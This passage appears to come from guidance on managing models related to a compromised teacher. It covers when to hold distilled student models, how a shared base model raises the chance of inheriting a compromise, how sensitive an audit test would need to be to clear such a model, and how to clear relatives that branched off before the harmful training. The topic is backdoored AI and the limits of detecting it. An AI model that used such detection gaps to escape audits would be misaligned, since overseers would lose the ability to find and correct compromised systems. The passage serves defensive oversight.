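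Operators should also hold student models that share a base model with a compromised teacher, even if the developers filtered the training data. For students with a different base, the case for a hold is stronger if they trained on the teacher's probabilities, or on its answers and plans in the area where it misbehaved. If they trained on only a modest amount of the teacher's text, on unrelated subjects, an operator could reasonably let them work with restricted permissions during testing.

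The earlier formula for a negative test shows how much the starting model matters. If the shares in Tang and colleagues' table were the chances of inheriting a compromise, a student that started from the same model as its teacher would have a 97% chance. At a 10% threshold, releasing it would require a test that detects 99.7% of compromised models. A student with different starting weights would have a 19% chance and need a test that detects 53%. The best tool in AuditBench detects 58%, which would be enough for the second student but far too low for the first. Real chances could be quite different, since the table describes animal preferences in small models.

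The best evidence for clearing a relative is a record showing that it branched off before the compromise. A model trained from a checkpoint saved before the harmful training does not inherit the harm through its weights, but it still needs checking if it later learned from the compromised model's outputs or trained in the same corrupted environment. For a model that does descend from the compromised one, the most convincing evidence would be that it does no worse than a clean derivative made the same way when tested on the known trigger with the tools and system prompt it uses in practice. If nobody knows the trigger, retraining from a clean checkpoint with a clean teacher's answers may be safer than trying to prove the suspect model harmless.
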